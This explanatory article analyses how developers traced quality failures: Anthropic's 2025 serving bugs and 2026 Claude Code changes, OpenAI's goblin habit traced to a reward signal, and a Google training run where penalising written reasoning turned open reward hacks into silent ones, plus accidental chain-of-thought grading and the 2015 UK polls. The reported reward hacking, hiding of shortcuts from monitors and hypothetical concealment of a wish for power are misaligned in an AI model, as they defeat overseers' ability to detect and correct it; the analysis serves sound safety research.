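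On 5 August Anthropic's system began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which engineers had set up for a coming version that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers unintentionally sent many more ordinary requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

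The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request went to a wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. Bad answers therefore came in runs, and some people got many more of them than others. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to a wrong server, so most users had no first-hand reason to believe the complaints.

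On 25 August Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers that used Google's chips. The fault sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that almost never fit the context, so English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic undid the change. Anthropic has not published the share of requests affected.

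The remaining fault was in how the software chose the next token. Claude computes a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random from the most probable ones, usually those that together account for 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. A large model runs on dozens of chips, so the software has to compare probabilities on different chips to find the highest.

In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its software for Google's chips occasionally dropped the most probable token when randomness was set to zero. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the fault to rounding. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, converted some of them to 32-bit. Two steps of the calculation could then rank different tokens as the most probable.

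In late August 2025 the engineers fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which they believed was no longer necessary. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model settings, this method returned completely wrong results, so the software could fail to consider the right next word even when Claude had computed it.

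Anthropic confirmed this compiler fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic also does not say what share of traffic this fault affected.

### Why the reports contradicted each other

The post-mortem's dates show what users of each model could have encountered.

| Model | Wrong servers | Stray characters | Compiler fault |
|---|---|---|---|
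| Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began 4 September | 25 August to 2 September | Suspected, never reproduced |
| Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | No | 25 to 28 August | No |
| Opus 3 | No | No | Suspected, until 12 September |
| Haiku 3.5 | No | No | Late August to 4 September |

In the last days of August, someone using Sonnet 4 might have been affected by all three faults, while someone using Opus 3 through Amazon was affected by none. One person saw Thai characters, another saw worse answers in long runs, and a third sent the same prompt twice and got one good answer and one bad one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as writing that the reports "didn't point to any single cause". Each fault explained only some of the reports, so anyone looking for one cause to fit them all would have had to reject every true cause.

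The early complaints also looked like those any popular product attracts. Anthropic began to investigate only in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Even then, it did not immediately connect the jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's routing change, which had seemed routine.

Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. In a passage of the post-mortem that Willison highlighted, Anthropic admits that these rules kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. A complaint on social media that Claude "feels dumber" may be true, but an engineer can do little with it without the prompt, the answer and the time of the request.

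### Why the tests did not detect the faults

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety tests and performance measurements before a server change reaches all users. Engineers also try the system by hand and release the change to a small group first. None of these checks revealed the faults. Anthropic says this was because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and because the company had relied too heavily on noisy tests. In a programming task, for example, Claude may write one wrong line, see the error message and correct it, so the task still counts as a pass.

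Tests that sampled live traffic would probably have shown little sign of the fault. When 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, the average score could have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every misdirected request had failed. The score on a test of 1,000 tasks with a true pass rate of 80% varies by about 2.5 points either way through chance. At the 16% peak, if misdirected requests had failed ten percentage points more often than usual, the average would have fallen by only 1.6 points. Anthropic has not published how much worse the misdirected answers were, so the real effect could have been smaller or larger.

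A test of overall quality was poorly suited to finding this kind of fault anyway. In a Hacker News comment that InfoQ quotes, Mike Hearn pointed to "the apparent absence of unit tests". A unit test checks one small part of a program against a known right answer. A unit test that compared the approximate method with an exact one, over a wide range of batch sizes, might have exposed the error without asking Claude any questions. Hearn complained that Anthropic's remedies relied even more heavily on evaluations of the model.

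Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve real users. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment.

### How Anthropic isolated the faults

The evidence is strongest for the compiler fault. Engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the error on Google's chips and gave the correct result on an ordinary processor. The program did not use Claude, so neither training nor the wording of a prompt could explain the error.

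Anthropic first noticed the fault in Haiku 3.5, which the other two faults had not affected, and undid the change there on 4 September. It then found user reports about Opus 3 that matched the fault, and undid the change there on 12 September. Despite a long investigation, it never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4, but it undid the change there as a precaution. The fault was probably easiest to recognise in Haiku because the reports about that model had one known cause, whereas those about Sonnet 4 reflected a mix of up to three.

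The compiler fault was also hard to diagnose because it could appear or disappear when engineers turned on a debugging tool or changed which operations ran before it. Failing to reproduce it was therefore weak evidence that it was absent.

The post-mortem gives less detail on how engineers found the other two faults. Anthropic reported the misdirected requests as shares of traffic, which suggests that it could count them in its records. Foreign characters are a distinctive symptom that a simple program can search for. These are good reasons to accept that the faults existed, but they don't establish that the three faults caused every complaint.

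On 9 September, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a running notice on its status page, that it had found and resolved two faults. On 12 September it added Opus 3 to the models affected by one of them, and its post-mortem of 17 September listed three faults. The early notice also mentioned continuing reports about Opus 4.1. The only fault Anthropic later attributed to that model lasted four days and ended on 28 August, so complaints about later dates would need another explanation.

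### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The next wave of complaints mostly concerned Claude Code, in which Claude reads files, runs commands and edits programs over a long session. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) reported three changes to the product that had made results worse. Two were deliberate changes whose effects the company had misjudged, and the third was a programming error. Anthropic's API was unaffected.

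On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how long Claude thinks before it answers or acts. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen, and long reasoning used up their allowances faster. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" on most tasks, with much shorter waits. Anthropic told users about the change in a message inside the product and let them switch back, but most stayed on medium. After further complaints, it restored the higher default on 7 April.

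Here the tests had detected a loss before release, but Anthropic misjudged how much it would matter. A result for "the majority of tasks" also may not hold for the hardest ones, where long reasoning is likely to help most. People who used Claude Code for difficult engineering may well have lost much more than the average user.

On 26 March Anthropic introduced a change meant to make old sessions cheaper and quicker to resume. The company temporarily stores a processed copy of each conversation, called a cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every request. The copy expires after a period without activity. If a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, so that there was less to reprocess, and then keep all new reasoning as usual.

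Because of a programming error, the deletion was repeated at every later turn in that session, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Claude continued to edit files, but without a record of why it had made its earlier edits. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices. The repeated deletions also made the stored copy useless, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the error on 10 April.

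On 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more detail. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, and several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the limit. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and measured the effects with a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

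The ablation is better evidence than a rise in complaints, because it held the model and the tasks constant and varied the prompt. But Anthropic does not name the test or report how many tasks it contained. Anthropic also ran several tests, and with enough of them one will probably show a drop by chance. The same drop appeared in two models, which makes chance less likely, though perhaps not by much, since both presumably did the same tasks.

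A drop of 3% is also hard to detect in a small test. Marginlab, an outside group, runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day and publishes how large a change it could reliably detect. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the threshold is about 13.8 percentage points for one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 for 350 tasks and 2.3 for 1,400. By the same calculation, detecting a 3-point change would take roughly 800 tasks.

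### Why Anthropic could not reproduce the complaints at first

Anthropic started looking into the reports in early March, but neither its tests nor its employees' own use of Claude Code initially showed the problems. Many employees were trying out new features on a different build from the one customers had, so their use could miss an error that depended on one particular piece of code.

Two unrelated experiments made the caching fault harder to find. One was an internal-only server experiment on message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public builds. The faulty code had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

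The fault also occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so an automated test that starts a fresh session for each task would never trigger it. Anthropic called it a "corner case", but Willison had 11 such sessions open when he read the post-mortem, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in recent ones. One developer's habits don't show how common the condition is, but they suggest that a condition rare in tests can be routine for the heaviest users, who are also the most likely to complain.

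Anthropic then tested its review process by giving the faulty code to its automated reviewer again, with access to the related code it needed for context. Opus 4.7 found the error and Opus 4.6 did not. The code therefore contained the information needed to catch the fault on 26 March, although Opus 4.7 had not yet been released. The engineers knew there was an error to find when they ran the test, and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on correct code.

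### Whether Anthropic weakened Claude deliberately

In both years Anthropic denied that it had deliberately made Claude worse. In September 2025 it wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load", and in April 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), users speculated that Anthropic was cutting costs or moving computing power to Mythos, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic acknowledged that it had lowered the default reasoning level but denied that the change was connected to either.

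The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD. VentureBeat reports that she analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions and 234,760 tool calls for a complaint she filed on 2 April. She found that from February Claude reasoned less, stopped early more often and tended to edit files before studying them.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that Anthropic had begun to hide Claude's reasoning from the interface in February. Saved transcripts would therefore lack reasoning that had taken place. That is a serious objection to her estimates of how much Claude reasoned, but it doesn't explain why Claude would edit files sooner. Cherny also named two real changes: Opus 4.6 began deciding for itself how long to think on 9 February, and the lower default took effect in early March.

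A commenter in the same discussion, who identified as the report's author, also alleged that Anthropic varied the depth of reasoning with the load on its servers, even for users who had chosen maximum effort. If so, the same task should get worse results at busy hours than at quiet ones. Laurenzo's records came from real work, where the tasks change from week to week, so they are much better evidence that something changed than of why it changed.

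The three changes in Anthropic's post-mortem also don't explain the whole decline, which by her dates started in February, before the earliest of them. The switch to letting the model decide how long to think is a possible cause, but Anthropic did not list it among the faults.

Much of the apparent decline on one benchmark came from the choice of questions, as in 2023. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark that tests whether models invent facts, announced that the accuracy of Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and called the model "nerfed", a gaming term for deliberately weakened. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the earlier result came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six shared tasks, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

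Marginlab's tracker used a fixed kind of task. Early in 2026 the forum user qwesr123 noted in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that the tracker showed a statistically significant fall of about 4% over a month. The post seems to predate the March change, so it can't confirm Anthropic's explanation, and we can't infer a motive from the fall alone.

*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) also cites a test by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. The test compared two different models, so it isn't evidence that either of them got worse over time.

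Users had some reason to suspect a shortage of computing power. In late March Anthropic made subscribers use up their session limits faster at busy hours. It said this was to manage demand, and expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. It told Nolan that its infrastructure was "stretched". Its early replies to complaints damaged trust. Nolan writes that the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and later said that some of the changes had been for users' benefit.

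Most details of the faults are evidence against a secret plan to save computing power. The caching error deleted stored copies that reduce the computing power requests need, so it added to the load that a company short of capacity would want to cut. The instruction on length lasted only four days. Lowering the default reasoning level did save computing power, but Anthropic announced the change in the product.

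Saving resources was still part of the motive for some of the changes. Anthropic called the deletion of old reasoning an efficiency improvement, and said it had knowingly accepted slightly weaker results at the default setting in return for speed and lower token use. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who suspected that "latency" was only an excuse for cutting costs. Nobody has shown that Anthropic secretly reduced quality because its servers were busy, but outsiders can't rule this out because they can't see the settings on those servers.

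A later episode gave sceptics a better argument. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that made it less effective at some requests about building advanced AI. Fortune (2026) quotes the system card, which calls the safeguard "not visible to the user" and estimates that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised after protests and promised to tell users whenever the safeguard applied. The stated reasons were national security and a ban on using Claude to build rivals, so the safeguard does not contradict the denials about server load. But it shows that Anthropic was willing to weaken some answers without telling users. Critics learned of the safeguard from the system card, and a general benchmark could hardly have revealed something that affects so few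 requests.

### Several faults at once, in two different places

The 2025 faults were in the software that runs the model on Anthropic's servers, while those in 2026 were in Claude Code, which controls the model's input and settings. Anthropic did not retrain the model in either case. The main evidence for 2026 is that Anthropic found its API and servers unaffected, though it does not describe how it checked. If the same model works well through the API but badly through Claude Code on identical tasks, the fault must be in Claude Code. This comparison would have been useless in 2025 because the API was among the services with faulty servers.

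When several faults overlap, undoing one change can give a misleading result. Anthropic restored the higher reasoning default on 7 April 2026, but the caching fault continued until 10 April. Someone who worked mainly in old sessions might have noticed little improvement on 8 April and concluded that the default had never mattered. VentureBeat describes a changelog entry for 7 April that covers business customers and people who pay by use but does not mention individual subscribers, so some individual subscribers may have kept the lower default for longer.

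The safest approach is to sort the complaints by model, version, date and type of session before looking for a cause, and then to find a group that only one fault could have affected. Complaints about Haiku 3.5 were such a group in 2025. In 2026, comparing a fresh session at high effort with one resumed after an hour would have isolated the caching fault, provided that the engineers used the same build as customers. Anthropic credited users who sent feedback from inside Claude Code or posted specific examples that it could reproduce. Such reports contain the details needed to sort the complaints.

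The same method can test whether an announced repair worked. InfoQ describes a Reddit user who reported that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic removed the word limits. The user added automatic reminders against five bad habits and got better results, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the reminders changed several things, including how carefully Claude checked its sources, so the improvement can't show that brevity was the cause. Deleting only the remaining instructions and repeating the same tasks would be a better test.

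The continuous testing of live servers that Anthropic promised in 2025 would probably have done little to prevent the problems in 2026, because the servers were working correctly. Anthropic has since promised to have more employees use the exact public build, to run broad tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually introduce changes that might reduce quality. These measures address the faults it found much more directly, but they could still miss another caching error if every test begins with a new session.

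## Two behaviours traced to training: OpenAI's goblins and Google's penalty on written reasoning

The complaints about Claude came from faults in the software around the model. When the fault is in the model itself, the developer has to find out what in training produced it. OpenAI and Google each published an account of such a case in 2026. OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. Google examined a training run in which a penalty for cheating had made a model write less about cheating, and checked whether the model also cheated less.

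### How OpenAI noticed the habit

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the investigators to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

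A rise of 175% makes a word 2.75 times as common, so a very rare word stays rare. OpenAI did not find the figures especially alarming. A single "little goblin" in an answer did no harm, and the habit had not lowered a test score or caused a jump in any training measurement.

Pre-release testing probably missed the habit because of a coverage gap, since nobody was counting how often the models mentioned creatures. That explanation is weaker for later models, because by the end of 2025 OpenAI knew from a count that the mentions had increased, yet GPT-5.4 used the words even more. OpenAI does not say in its post-mortem whether anyone repeated the count before releasing GPT-5.4. If someone did, the goblins in that model were also a case of an overruled warning, though about a very minor fault.

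### Splitting the traffic by personality

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which changed the system prompt. In the "Nerdy" prompt, OpenAI instructed the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI divided ChatGPT's traffic by personality and found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

The word was about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere. If 100,000 responses contained 300 mentions, Nerdy would account for 2,500 of the responses and 200 of the mentions, or 8 mentions per 100 responses. The other 97,500 responses would contain 100 mentions, or about 0.1 per 100. The ratio does not depend on the assumed total of 300.

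OpenAI used the split to test a rival explanation, that goblins had become fashionable on the internet. A fashion would reach the model through newer training text or through what people typed, so it should affect every personality to a similar degree. The 78-fold difference is strong evidence that fashion was not the whole explanation. Fashion could still have contributed, because a playful personality might take up a playful fashion more readily than a sober one.

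People who chose Nerdy may have been more interested in fantasy games, but that could hardly explain the whole difference. If the model mentioned goblins only when discussing fantasy games, and 1% of other responses discussed those games, then 78% of Nerdy responses would have had to discuss them.

The system prompt is a more serious alternative explanation. A model told to be playful might mention goblins even if its training hadn't encouraged them, and OpenAI accepts that the prompt partly explained the quirkiness. Mentions fell for GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March. If Nerdy's users had moved to other personalities and received typical answers there, the fall should have been about two-thirds. But the fall doesn't show whether the prompt or training was responsible, because retiring the personality removed both the prompt and any habits that the model showed only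 under that prompt.

### Checking the reward signals

The habit had grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the part of training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. Investigators used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to compare responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning. They compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the responses with either word.

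In 76.2% of the datasets (collections of training tasks) that OpenAI audited, responses with creature words scored higher than those without. The figure doesn't show how much higher, but even a small advantage can have a large effect because training applies it repeatedly. If each round of training raised the odds of a creature word by 2%, the odds would be about 52 times as high after 200 rounds.

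How surprising the result is depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI doesn't give. The smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them positive. If creature words had no bearing on the score, a signal would favour them in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3% of the time. Anyone who checked 20 unrelated signals would have roughly a one-in-four chance of finding at least one with a result this strong. Chance is a less likely explanation in OpenAI's case, because the traffic had pointed to Nerdy as the most likely cause before the audit.

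Comparing responses to the same task is a big improvement on comparing users, because the subject of the conversation can't explain the difference in scores. But it doesn't prove that the signal favoured the word itself. A response with a goblin in it may be livelier throughout, and the signal may have rewarded the liveliness. The habit would grow either way, because training makes the whole response more likely, including the goblin. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in otherwise identical responses and scoring them again, but it doesn't report having done so.

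The audit is still the closest OpenAI came to showing a cause, because a reward signal that favours creature words will make them more frequent unless something else in training counteracts it. OpenAI blamed the April flattery on a signal based on thumbs-up ratings, but did not publish a similar comparison.

Proof would require retraining the model without the Nerdy signal, though a better measurement of the signal's influence would also help. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. For the goblins, estimating the size of each pressure would be much more informative than counting the datasets in which it was positive.

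### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared under other settings. To see whether the habit was spreading, staff tracked mentions during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. In an invented example, mentions would triple from 2 to 6 per 100 responses with the prompt and from 2 to 6 per 10,000 without it.

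This result also weakens two of the rival explanations. If the Nerdy prompt alone had been responsible, a model that received it throughout should have mentioned goblins at a steady rate, but the rate rose. A new internet trend would not explain the rise either, because during reinforcement learning the model learns from scores on its own responses.

It's less certain that the habit spread from Nerdy responses to the others. OpenAI writes only that the evidence "suggests" it did. Mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt may have risen together because of a common cause, such as another reward signal that favoured whimsical metaphors under every prompt. OpenAI could test this by repeating the training without the Nerdy reward. If the habit had spread from Nerdy responses, mentions without the prompt should stop rising too.

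OpenAI also describes how the habit could have spread. Developers reuse some of a model's responses as examples for it, or a later model, to imitate. If the reward favours responses that mention goblins, the model writes more of them, some end up among the examples, and imitating those examples strengthens the habit. When OpenAI searched the examples used for GPT-5.5, it found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It investigated further and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were tics too, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

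The search established that the habit could have spread this way, but not how much of the spread this explains. To measure that, OpenAI would have to delete the examples and train again. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* is more definite than OpenAI, reporting as fact that a feedback loop carried the habit to other modes.

### Why GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins

OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality and still used the words more often than GPT-5.4 had. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt.

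This time, employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. According to The Decoder, OpenAI responded with a standing instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can run the same tasks with and without it and count the creatures mentioned. Because only the instruction would differ, the comparison would show how much of the habit it suppresses, but not where the habit came from.

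The post-mortem gives no figures for a model trained after the repairs. A sharp fall in the behaviour in such a model would support OpenAI's explanation, but because OpenAI both removed the signal and filtered the data, it wouldn't show which change had the larger effect.

Telling a model not to mention goblins is a reasonable fix when people object to the word itself, but it would be a poor one if the word were only a symptom of another fault, as the behaviour in Google's training run was.

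### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. A model working on a programming task might write that it will return the values the tests expect without solving the problem, which makes the shortcut easy to detect.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run shows how a developer could wrongly believe it had removed a behaviour. It did not form part of any model that Google released, so it doesn't explain anything that users encountered. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

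Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results from the report:

- The frequency of hacking-related terms fell by 61% over the course of training.
- Features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking increased by 26%.
- The share of reward hacks that happened silently, without any mention, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### What each percentage measures

The 61% is a fall in the use of certain words. The other figures don't fit very well with a 61% fall in shortcuts that the model openly discussed. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some number of tasks at the start of training, and that a 26% increase in the signs of hacking means it took 126 in the same number of tasks at the end.

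| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Taken silently | 11 | 46 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |

On these assumptions, openly mentioned shortcuts fell by only about 10%, while silent ones roughly quadrupled. The number of words about shortcuts could have fallen much further if the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts but more briefly, or if it stopped writing about shortcuts it considered and rejected. Openly mentioned shortcuts probably did not fall by 61%, because the silent share would then imply that all shortcuts together had fallen by about 45%, and the signs of hacking in the solutions suggest no such improvement.

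The third figure is a share of the shortcuts, so a silent share of 36.4% doesn't mean that the model cheated on more than a third of its tasks. The share could also rise without any new silent cheating if the model gave up only the shortcuts it used to mention.

False alarms could have a similar effect. An honest solution that a grader wrongly marks as a shortcut will usually not mention cheating, so it will look like silent cheating. If all 11 silent cases at the start were such mistakes, their number stayed the same, and the model really did cheat less, the total would have to fall from 100 to about 31 for the silent share to reach 36.4%. Signs of hacking would then have dropped steeply, but they rose by 26%.

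A developer who saw only the 61% figure would probably have concluded that the penalty worked. A search of the written reasoning would have found much less of the language that reveals shortcuts. The penalty had in effect created a coverage gap, because a test that looks only for admissions misses shortcuts the model takes without mentioning them.

In a similar run after Google had removed the written reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison is much better evidence than the fall alone, since a model's style can drift during training for many reasons. But the runs were similar, not identical, and other differences between them may have mattered.

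The comparison also covers only what the model wrote. Models often find more shortcuts as training goes on, so the 26% rise may have had nothing to do with the penalty. To attribute the extra cheating to the penalty, Google would also need to compare the solutions from the two runs.

### Why a penalty can favour silence

A model can avoid this kind of penalty by solving the task honestly or by continuing to cheat without mentioning it. Training reinforces whichever gets more reward, and the model does not need to intend to deceive.

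Suppose a successful shortcut earns 1 point, the penalty for a detected shortcut is also 1 point, and the model loses 0.1 points if it keeps the shortcut out of its written reasoning, because it then reasons a little less well. Cheating openly earns nothing, and cheating silently earns 0.9 points if undetected. Honest work earns 1 point multiplied by its chance of success, so it scores higher than undetected cheating only on tasks the model can solve more than 90% of the time. On an impossible task, honest work earns nothing, so silent cheating scores higher on average as long as the monitor catches it less than 90% of the time.

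These numbers are invented, but Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, reaches similar conclusions with a mathematical model of reinforcement learning. A penalty can restore honest effort on tasks that the system is confident it can solve. On other tasks, it replaces open cheating with concealed cheating whenever concealment reduces the reward by less than the penalty would and still leaves more reward than honest work. Hochberg finds that withdrawing the reward for cheating, or rewarding honest reports that a task can't be solved, doesn't always favour concealment.

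Hochberg also proposes comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one. Without an independent check, a developer can't tell whether training has stopped a behaviour or only hidden it. In Google's run, the solutions provided something close to such a check. Signs of hacking fell in the reasoning, where the penalty was applied, but rose in the solutions.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) try a different remedy in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. When a monitor detects a shortcut, their method confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which they delete afterwards. In their experiments, this also prevented shortcuts that the monitor had missed, but they tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

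### Similar accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Other developers have also exposed written reasoning to scores in training by mistake. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought) that Anthropic did this in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI built a system to search for similar mistakes and found them in the training of several of its models.

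Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's evidence that its mistake did little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the automated graders' scores. OpenAI's measure of how much a reader can learn from a model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant, the company reran the training and again found no effect on that measure. Redwood judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused it.

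These findings are consistent with Google's. Google directly penalised what the model wrote about shortcuts, whereas OpenAI's graders could see the reasoning but, as far as OpenAI could measure, made little use of it. The effect may also have been too small or too narrow to measure. Affected episodes made up 1.5% of the total for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and Redwood imagines a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of them. If the grader lowered the model's score only when it mentioned the wish, the model could learn to stop mentioning it while OpenAI's general measure stayed the same. Redwood puts the chance of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3%, but the published evidence doesn't rule it out.

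### What made these causes easier to trace

OpenAI could count mentions of goblins with a simple search, much as Anthropic's engineers could search for stray Thai characters in 2025, whereas flattery is much harder to count. OpenAI also had records of the responses, the scores and the examples used in training. Anthropic searched its training data too, after Claude's break-ins during security tests.

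OpenAI could also compare Nerdy responses with the rest, and Google could compare against a run in which the reasoning was out of view. If the goblins had been equally common under every personality, splitting the traffic by personality would not have pointed to a cause, and OpenAI would have had to search far more reward signals.

OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data, so a low goblin count in a later model would not show that the rewards used in training had stopped favouring whimsical metaphors. To check that, OpenAI would have to count whimsical metaphors that use words it did not filter.

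## The British polls of 2015: popular explanations put to the test

OpenAI and Google traced the faults in their models using training records that outsiders cannot inspect. Pollsters have sometimes been more open. After the British general election of 7 May 2015, nine polling companies gave their raw data to an independent inquiry, which could test the popular explanations for the polls' failure against the votes cast.

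On average, the final polls put the Conservatives and Labour level on 34% each. *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls* (Sturgis, Baker and colleagues, 2016) lists twelve final polls, eleven of which had the two parties within two points of each other. The Conservatives won by 38% to 31%, a lead of 6.6 points before rounding.

All eleven polls erred towards Labour, whereas bad luck in choosing whom to interview would have scattered the errors on both sides of the true lead. YouGov interviewed about 10,000 people and BMG about 1,000, yet both put the Conservatives and Labour level at 34%. Sturgis, Kuha and colleagues, who were members of the inquiry, later estimated how far chance could have moved the figures of nine companies by drawing 10,000 new samples from each company's own respondents (*An assessment of the causes of the errors*). The resulting 95%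 range did not include the true lead for any of the nine. A developer can redraw its test prompts in the same way, but the method works much better for a party with a third of the vote than for a rare behaviour, because if a test contains no case of the behaviour, no sample drawn from it will contain one either.

The 2015 polls' average error on the two main parties' shares was 3.3 points, only slightly larger than the 3.1 points in 1997. Few people remember 1997 as a polling failure, because the polls correctly forecast a Labour landslide. AI developers probably also investigate embarrassing errors more often than other errors of similar size.

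### What earlier inquiries had blamed

In 1970 most of the final polls put Labour ahead, but the Conservatives won. The main report on the failure attributed it almost entirely to late swing, meaning that voters changed their minds after the last interviews. Crewe (1997), in *Victims of the silent minority*, points out that the pollsters had stopped interviewing about three days before the vote. Only Opinion Research Centre continued until the eve of the election, and only its poll put the Conservatives ahead. This is what we would expect if there had been a late swing, although a single poll could also have been right by luck. The Spectator's *Poole's leaky theory* reported in 1971 that the pollsters were unanimous about the late swing.

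The failure of 1992 was larger. The last four polls gave Labour an average lead of about one point, and the Conservatives won by nearly eight. Interviewing had continued almost to election day, so voters had much less time to change their minds afterwards. An inquiry for the Market Research Society attributed the error to late swing, poorly chosen quotas, and Conservatives who would not say how they meant to vote. *Faulty poll methods blamed for wrong election forecasts* (Macintyre, 1994) reported that late swing probably accounted for no more than a third of the error.

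Quotas set how many people of each age, sex and social class interviewers must find. In 1992 the polling companies based theirs largely on a survey that did not match the 1991 census. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Getting Opinion Polls ‘Right’* (1997) shows that skilled manual workers made up 25.0% of people in the survey but 21.2% in the census. The polls therefore included too many people from groups that leaned to Labour. According to Prospect, the inquiry thought that no single error was large and that the damage came from the errors adding up.

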